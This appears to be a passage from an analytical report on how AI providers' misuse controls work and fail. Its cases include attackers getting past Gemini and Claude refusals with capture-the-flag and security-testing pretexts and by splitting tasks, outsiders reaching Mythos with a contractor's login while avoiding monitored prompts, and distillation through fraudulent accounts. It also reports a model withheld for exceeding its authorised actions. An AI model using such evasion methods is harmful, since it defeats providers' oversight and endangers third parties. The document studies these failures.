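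OpenAI learned that the work had moved elsewhere only because the user came back for editing. If the user had taken the editing elsewhere too, it would have looked from OpenAI's records as if the planners had given up. The refusal left the account open, and OpenAI saw the wider campaign before it banned the account.

Status reports are weak evidence of what an organisation did, because staff may exaggerate to please their superiors, but OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in these reports. The need to check reports against online activity became clearer in October 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a Russian campaign whose operators had asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for.

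A refused user can also try again with the same model. In November 2025, Google described how hackers linked to China asked its Gemini model for weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. When Gemini refused, they claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, a legal hacking contest, and got useful information. They later used the same excuse for other requests. The hackers learned from the refusal which wording to avoid, so it delayed them only briefly.

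Anthropic reported the same month that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive testing, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and notified the victims and the authorities.

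Researchers disagree about how much Claude contributed. Dupont and colleagues note that its hallucinations, or invented results, made the attackers less effective. Hughes and colleagues point out that the group used Claude to coordinate widely available open-source tools rather than to develop new ones, and they cite a rebuttal that infers a high failure rate. If that is right, the ban slowed the group more than it limited what the group could do, because its members could still run the same tools by hand. Anthropic could not see whether they did so after it closed the accounts.

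### Fraud and propaganda with little refused

Many published cases involve no refusal. In one that OpenAI calls Date Bait, a network very likely based in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. OpenAI's models wrote advertisements, powered a flirtatious chatbot receptionist and translated messages between supervisors and staff. They also produced daily reports on each victim, including the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment.

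Much of this resembles ordinary sales work, and the scammers appear to have had little fear of OpenAI. Some told ChatGPT that they worked in scam centres, and at least one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. Their messages suggested they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI eventually banned the ChatGPT accounts and one business customer.

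A second Cambodian network posed as law firms that could recover money for victims of earlier scams. It mostly asked OpenAI's models for translations, but they also produced fake membership cards for a lawyers' association. Translation requests are hard to refuse without inconveniencing millions of honest users. Producing the cards was a clearer failure, since few people have an innocent reason to forge a lawyer's credentials.

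These bans evidently did not drive the wider Cambodian scam industry away from ChatGPT. In August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI closed the accounts of another operation, in the border town of Poipet, after a tip from WhatsApp. It also blocked new registrations, which suggests that it expected the scammers to return. Nothing shows that the same people ran all three operations.

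Propagandists used ChatGPT for even less of their work. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that promoted a fake Israeli think tank. The operators were in Russia, where OpenAI blocks its services, and got past the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*). They used ChatGPT to write social media posts and remove wording that might identify them as Russian speakers.

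The campaign's operators filled the think tank's website without using OpenAI's models. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of real academics' work. If ChatGPT had refused to write articles for the operators, they would have lost nothing, because they already had an easier source. The campaign reached few people.

Another Russian campaign, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), had more influence. Its operators set up a research centre aimed at Latin America and hired local people to interview experts and write reports for it. The staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI found evidence that the campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

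The operators used ChatGPT for internal reports and some public material, while the unwitting employees did much of the research. Losing access to every AI model would still have left the operators with those employees. The same loss would probably have hampered the Iranian campaign more, since its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and to write emails pitching them to real news outlets under the names of invented journalists.

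OpenAI traced nearly 100 of these articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The campaign kept placing articles for more than a year before OpenAI exposed it, though the accounts may not have used ChatGPT throughout, and OpenAI may have watched for some time before acting.

### Who gets caught

The forum users who complained about refusals seem to have lost more than the organised groups did. The phisher's calculation would predict this, because a beginner's only alternative may be a slow model on an old computer, while a state agency can run a good model on its own machines and employ people to do the rest of the work.

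Researchers also learn about the two groups in different ways. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they learned little about closed gangs or people who only talk in private. Providers choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in appearing vigilant. The published cases cannot show what share of refused users gives up.

Detected cases probably over-represent careless misusers. A scammer who tells ChatGPT his occupation is easier to catch than one who follows forum advice to remove every identifying detail. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between early 2024 and August 2026. That figure could rise because misuse increases or because OpenAI gets better at finding it.

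Tips from other companies reduce this bias a little. WhatsApp could see scammers contacting their victims, while OpenAI could see them drafting and translating messages. Such cooperation matters more when misusers work across several services. OpenAI warns that they may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, and the user linked to Chinese law enforcement apparently did so after the refusal.

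### The forums in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. Mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026. AI coding assistants had become normal on forums less concerned with programming, while members of more technical forums still argued over whether using them showed a lack of skill. The researchers continued to describe criminals' adoption of AI as piecemeal and advised the authorities not to panic.

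The newer evidence is thinner than the original study. A language model selected 548 of the 575 additional threads that the researchers read closely, so at most 27 came only from the other two samples. The researchers had earlier warned against relying on the model's selections. According to the University of Edinburgh summary, the study had passed peer review by early May, so the reviewers could not have seen the last two months of data.

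The extension covers the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but ordinary forum users had no authorised access to that model. It covers only the first weeks of the public version, Claude Fable 5, and ends before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Forum users' low opinion of AI as a hacking tool was therefore based mostly on weaker models. A more capable model would give them more reason to look for a way past the controls, and they would lose more if they failed to find one.

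Dupont told Help Net Security that researchers could watch for wider adoption by counting the criminal products that sellers advertise as using AI. Sellers have little reason to hide this, though Dupont cautions that advertising a product doesn't prove anyone uses it. He expects fraud to benefit from AI sooner than malware, partly because individuals have weaker automated defences than organisations.

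## Cases in which controls failed or were not applied

A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although Anthropic had reserved it for the partners in Project Glasswing. Controls failed at other points in four more cases from 2025 and 2026. Rival companies allegedly used a model's answers to copy it, a banned user came back, a provider left out a restriction, and an intelligence unit apparently broke its provider's terms while the provider was not checking compliance.

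### A contractor's login

Bloomberg first reported the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model on 21 April 2026, two weeks after the launch. According to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's findings, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the users met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that they knew about Anthropic's past practices from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

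The address alone would probably not have been enough to gain access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used that person's credentials.

The access itself is well supported, because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence at that stage that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

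Anthropic was relying on a short list of approved organisations, which in effect meant trusting everyone who worked for them or their suppliers. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. His reasoning holds even if nearly all of them are careful. If 3,000 people had access and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95 percent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only reason he gave was that a random online group had got it.

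The group reportedly used one of the world's strongest hacking models to build simple websites. Its members described themselves as curious, and curiosity may fully explain what they did. However, Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they avoided security prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If so, monitoring changed how people used the model after the access list had failed to keep them out. This would count as deterrence only if some of them had wanted to use the model for hacking, and nothing in these reports suggests that they did.

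The same caution helped them stay hidden. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from journalists, and the group could still use the model when Bloomberg published. Criminals would have had less reason to give a reporter a demonstration. To benefit from the model, they would also have had to send suspicious requests, which would have given Anthropic a better chance of catching them through its monitoring.

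### Copying a model through its answers

Distilling a model that is on general sale does not require access to a restricted system. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

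The requests were mostly harmless when read one at a time. Anthropic cites a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which a developer can use to teach another model to reason. They also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so that its scores could guide the other model's training.

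Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access from resellers. These resellers spread requests over large networks of accounts, some on Anthropic's own service and some on cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

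Capping queries, as Shevlane suggests, would not have helped much here. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, and a busy programmer could easily send that many. A cap low enough to stop the copying would also stop many honest customers. An effective cap would have to apply to the whole network of accounts, which the provider would first have to recognise.

Anthropic recognised these networks, so the failure was more in prevention than in detection. It found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The announcement describes better detection and stricter checks on the account types that resellers most often exploited, such as educational accounts, but it calls the campaigns increasingly intense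 and sophisticated and does not claim that they had ended.

These remain one company's accusations, and Fortune (2026) reported them as such. Anthropic says it is highly confident in the attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The announcement does not include the underlying records, so readers cannot check these matches. Anthropic also has reasons to present the threat as serious, because it competes with all three companies and used the announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports.

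Even if the attributions are right, the number of exchanges measures how much the developers collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack its safeguards, but it reported no tests of the three companies' models. If Anthropic is right, distillation would make its refusals less effective against other people, because a phisher whom Claude refuses could turn to a model trained on Claude's answers, especially if its developer published the parameters. Banning the accounts afterwards prevents further collection, but the developers keep the answers they already have.

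### A ban without a call to the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured.

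OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of the suspect in the Canadian shooting in June 2025, months before the attack. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), an ARY News article citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees discussed referring the case to the police. They decided against it because they did not see the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI's threshold required.

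The monitoring therefore worked about eight months before the attack. Closing the account could only remove access to a chatbot, which a person doesn't need to carry out a shooting. O'Leary's letter does not suggest that ChatGPT helped with the attack. Giving the reviewers' information to the police might have done more good than the ban, although nobody can know whether a police visit would have prevented the shooting.

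The ban also failed to keep her out. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police. CIPPIC writes of "various accounts" after the ban, while O'Leary acknowledges one. The letter does not describe what she used the second account for, so it is established that she regained access, but not that she got help with violence.

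O'Leary promised to improve detection of returning users, review the automated systems' thresholds, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. She also wrote that under its new referral rules, OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases and can refer a user who may be about to commit violence even if the conversation doesn't mention a target, a means and a time. She said OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under these rules.

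In her letter, written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier. OpenAI therefore seems to have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting without going back to this account, which it had already closed. A provider that changes its threshold could apply the new criteria to accounts it recently banned, at least while it still holds the conversations.

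Lower thresholds for reporting users to the police also have drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans 10,000 users a year for violent conversations and that five of them later attack someone. Reporting every banned user would give the police 2,000 names for each attacker, and many would belong to people writing fiction or expressing anger. If users knew about the reporting, some people in distress might stop talking to the chatbot. A few people planning violence might be deterred, or might just keep their plans out of the conversation.

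Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### A provider that allowed what others refused

Elon Musk's company xAI offers its Grok chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Grok typically refused to generate nudity but complied with these requests. It produced up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a 24-hour period, according to one analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

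Grok had hardly any controls to defeat. Users typed ordinary requests in public and got what they asked for. A defence of Grok quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which is a poor description of such requests. xAI also had notice of the problem, because Grok was already producing sexually explicit images in response to requests such as "take off her clothes" in May 2025 (Michigan Public, 2026). That summer xAI added a "spicy mode" to Grok's separate app. Since xAI had been promoting adult content as a feature, commercial motives probably mattered more than the honest misjudgement behind the unilateralist's curse.

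Grok posted its images on X, so outsiders could see and study the misuse, which they could not have done with a private chatbot. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok.

Regulators responded within days. Ofcom (2026), which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It cited reports of images showing adults undressed and sexualised images of children that might amount to child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the service blocked. Several other countries demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok.

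X first limited the image-editing features to paying customers. This made misuse more expensive and easier to trace, since X had subscribers' payment details, but subscribers could still use the features. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. X also blocked the creation of such images from scratch, but only in places where they are illegal.

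Reports on the morning of 15 January suggested that the first version of the restrictions still let people in the UK, France and Belgium make images of real people in swimwear. Taylor Wessing explains that the changes reportedly covered the chatbot's public posts but not the Grok Assistant, another way of using the same model on X. Ofcom welcomed the new measures that day and kept its investigation open. The public outcry and the threats from several governments came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which made X act, but X had left the feature in place until then.

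Of the five cases, Grok is the best evidence that ordinary refusals restrain people. Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, and Ofcom had fined the operator of one such site for poor age checks. Anyone determined to make these images could have used one of those tools. Yet a very large number of images appeared once a mainstream product would make them in response to a single public request. Many of the people who asked had presumably not been using the specialist sites, so the small effort of finding one had been enough to deter them.

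The size of that effect is uncertain because nobody has a comparable count of images from the specialist sites, and because some people were probably following a trend that spread because X displayed the results to everyone. These casual users resemble the men in the warning experiments, many of whom gave up at a single obstacle, and differ greatly from someone who has planned a phishing campaign.

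### A customer the provider did not inspect

Microsoft faced a much more determined customer in its dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit. The company sells software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry. Its terms forbid uses such as mass surveillance of civilians and require customers to keep humans in charge of AI systems.

In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service, or that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

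On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. A follow-up report in the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, cites sources who estimated that a Dutch data centre held up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings. Sources said people in the unit summed up the project as "a million calls an hour".

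Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft reached this conclusion from its own accounts, documents and messages. It did not open the ministry's files, because it promises customers not to.

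Microsoft therefore relied on a contract as its control, and had chosen not to look at the evidence most likely to reveal a breach. Zero data retention creates a similar gap, but in this case the data existed and Microsoft did not read it. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that its sources had information Microsoft could not access. The May review had found no evidence of a breach partly because Microsoft could not reach the people who knew about the recordings, or because they did not tell the reviewers.

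Some of them may have worked for Microsoft. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in 2026 that the head of the Israeli subsidiary had left after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), citing that report, says one question was whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft's final account does not mention the departure.

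Microsoft's review confirms less than the press reported because nobody at the company read the files. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the calls to identify targets and prepare airstrikes. Microsoft's findings cover storage and AI services and neither confirm nor refute that claim.

The surveillance probably did not stop. Sources said that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled any services. They said it planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services, and neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the Guardian's questions. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft also notes the reports of a planned move to a competitor. If the reports are right, publicity prompted the unit to move the project before the access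 control took effect.

Moving the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre may even have reduced outside scrutiny, because they were subject to European law there. Amazon and Google have committed to building data centres in Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, partly to keep official data out of foreign regulators' reach, according to The Decoder. It is not publicly known whether the recordings ended up in Israel, but Israeli defence units have reportedly moved much of their other cloud work to Amazon and Google.

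Microsoft's action was also narrow. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid called it unprecedented but complained that the company had cut off "only one unit" and left most of its military contract in place. *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (The National, June 2026) reported that Microsoft's final statement promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts. Microsoft has also given employees a way to report misuse anonymously, which makes sense because a company that will not read its customers' files must learn about misuse from people.

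### Why these failures give no failure rate

Journalists revealed two of the five failures, Mythos and Microsoft. We can't estimate what share of all failures journalists discover from these five cases, because failures that reach the press are much easier to learn about than those that don't. For example, researchers can't study a case in which a contractor shares a login with a friend and never tells anyone.

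A service with more known failures may have better controls than one with fewer. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse each of two services. At the first, 50 succeed, and the provider finds and publishes 20 of those cases. At the second, 200 succeed, but the provider hardly looks, and reporters uncover five. The public record would contain four times as many failures at the first service, although its controls fail only a quarter as often. Anthropic's disclosure of 24,000 fraudulent accounts is hard to compare with other providers' records for the same reason. A competitor that reported none might have had fewer, or it might not have searched.

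A failure rate can also vary enormously with the choice of denominator. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so one missed attacker among them looks like an extremely rare error. The relevant group might instead be everyone whose account it banned for violent conversations, or only those whose cases employees considered sending to the police. O'Leary's letter includes neither number. For Microsoft, the denominator could be all its customers or only the few intelligence agencies with both a reason and the means to run mass surveillance.

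People who give up on attempts at misuse are also missing from the record. Adding more failures to the list would not fix this, because these people do not appear in cases where something went wrong.

Providers could partly measure how often their access controls fail. OpenAI could investigate a random sample of banned accounts to find how many of their owners returned, including those whose cases never made the news. Anthropic could hire testers to try to reach a restricted model through randomly chosen partners and vendors, and publish how many succeeded. The tests would show how often such attempts succeed, but the number of real intruders would also depend on how many people try.

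## Whether providers keep their commitments

A provider can also weaken its controls on purpose. Classifiers and staff to read flagged conversations cost money, and identity checks turn customers away. A bank that relies on Anthropic or OpenAI to hold back phishers is relying on them to maintain these controls when a rival launches a cheaper or less restricted model. Most large developers have published promises about their safeguards.

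A provider's commitment is credible if outsiders can observe a breach, a breach would harm the provider, and the provider has the power to comply. Customers cannot easily check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to delete unflagged conversations after 30 days, because they cannot look inside its storage. OpenAI's policy of blocking its services in Russia is easier to check, since anyone there can try to sign up. A breach might lead to a fine, a lost contract or the resignation of angry employees. A provider can lose the power to comply if a government orders it to do something else.

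Counting only broken promises would favor the companies that promised least, because weak promises are easier to keep. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development can keep its word without ever pausing, while one that promises to pause breaks its word if it carries on.

### What companies put in writing

Developers make their fullest promises in frontier safety frameworks, policies that describe which safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers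 scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33 and G42's at 24. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind's scored 20 percent, xAI's 16 and Cohere's, the lowest, 8. The median was 18. A framework combining the best passage on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could promise much more just by copying one another.

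These scores are based on companies' documents, so a company with an excellent policy would do well even if nobody followed it, and careful staff would not make up for a vague one. Stelling and colleagues also chose a demanding standard because they wanted to measure how far AI companies are from industries that have managed serious risks for decades.

The frameworks are weaker on misuse than on theft. A framework combining the companies' best passages would score 74 percent on protecting model files but 40 percent on safeguards such as filters and monitoring of use. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 43 percent on checking whether safeguards still work, and six companies scored 10 percent or less.

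Outsiders would also struggle to tell if a provider broke a commitment. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on letting other organisations repeat their safeguard tests, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to roughly annual third-party reviews, but these would cover whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

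Most frameworks are clearer about who decides whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the 12 earned at least half marks for explaining how the company would decide this. Senior executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, although its board can overrule them.

### Broken promises and unverifiable ones

In 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the signatories on public evidence of what they had done to meet their commitments. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, each scored at least 60 percent.

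Apple's score does not prove that it broke its commitments. The government set up no way to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them, and many were vaguely worded, so a company that complied in private would have looked much the same as one that did nothing.

OpenAI's White House score of 83 percent is also compatible with its framework score of 33 percent from Stelling and colleagues, because the first measures how much a company had visibly done about its promises and the second measures how much it had promised. A company could do well on the White House measure even if it had promised little, as long as it published a lot.

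Some companies have clearly broken their commitments. Six that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral AI and MiniMax, had not done so when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Anyone could see that these documents were missing, but neither promise came with a penalty, so the companies risked little more than criticism.

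A broken commitment on access controls would be harder to spot. If a provider quietly relaxed the classifier that catches phishing, its customers would notice at most slightly fewer refusals. Researchers could detect the change by sending the same test requests every month, much as Timm and colleagues tested four developers' models in July 2026.

### How promises change

Companies can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The table compares earlier and later wording in three companies' frameworks.

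| Company and revision | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts would test its safeguards | May show vetted experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Monitoring after release would draw on misuse incidents, continued testing and data on how staff handle alerts | Monitoring after release, with no detail |
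| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | No provision for comparing its risk with competitors' | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | Would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | No pledge to pause on its own |

xAI's change from "would" to "may" turned a promise that it could break into one that it can hardly break at all. This matters for deterrence, because a user who plans violence has less to fear from a company that keeps its options open. xAI may still call the police just as quickly as before. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public policy while tightening its private practice. But neither xAI nor Google DeepMind gave a clear justification for these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies learned something or gave something up.

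### Anthropic's pledge to pause

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework like its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In the original version, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and explained the change.

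Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

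Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than its reputation suggested. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who pushed for the change points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. Version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Because the company itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate, outsiders would have found a breach hard to prove.

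Even so, under the collective-action argument, the pledge no longer applies in the situation where it was most useful, when rivals are close behind and a pause would lose Anthropic customers. Anthropic now says that it cannot commit itself alone in that case. It says it will instead match the stricter industry-wide standards when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but it does not restrain Anthropic if they refuse.

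The new version of Anthropic's policy keeps more of the commitment to access controls than of the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its own plans include maintaining or improving its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. Those protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Outsiders can check this promise more easily than a pledge to pause, because they can attack the classifiers and publish the results. The policy doesn't cover phishing.

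Other parts of the policy are less binding. Anthropic describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" and will publicly grade its own progress towards them. It promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months and aims to have independent experts review the reports. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between September 2023 and February 2026, about one every seven months, and updated its policy page again in May. A software firm that builds a product around the current safeguards should expect the terms to change during the product's life.

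### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI made a similar reservation in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It would first have to confirm the release, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

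The argument for such a clause is that people blocked by one provider can turn to another. If the phisher can get equally good emails from a rival without filters, OpenAI's strict filters do little to protect the bank but still annoy honest customers. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's argument that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

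Some researchers fear that companies will weaken their standards together. If each company measures itself against the others, one company's weaker standards lower the baseline for all. This can increase harm even if the others stay stricter than the worst provider. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies independently block 95, 90 and 50 percent of a certain kind of harmful request. Someone who tries each company once has a 57 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the two stricter companies relax to 60 percent because they compare themselves with the third, that chance rises to 82 percent.

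The damage is greater among people who never try another provider. Someone who uses only the strictest company would succeed 5 percent of the time before the change and 40 percent after it. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out a cut like this one, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The requirement to announce the change helps, since it lets outsiders see when OpenAI uses the clause and challenge its reasons.

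### Restraint that costs money

Giving up revenue is better evidence of a company's intentions than publishing a policy. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up sales from a new flagship model while its competitors were releasing theirs.

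OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is only indirect evidence about access controls, because the problem was the model's own behaviour rather than misuse by customers. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and if it had released the model anyway, outsiders might never have learned of the results. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a lot for safety, but not that anyone could have forced it to. OpenAI has since introduced GPT-6.2 Astra.

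Anthropic has made smaller sacrifices aimed directly at misuse. The company says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that storing customers' data for 30 days has real drawbacks in its dealings with them. It also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it believed were harmless, and in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. Customers can see the extra refusals, so they would probably notice if Anthropic abandoned that policy. The storage rule has been less firm, since Anthropic later exempted some businesses from it.

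### An order to cut off foreign users

A provider's commitments are less reliable if a government can overrule them. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

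The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested on the same task could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product, no leading company could release a new model.

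This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a strong interest in getting its models back on sale. Anthropic also says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, which makes the decision hard for outsiders to assess.

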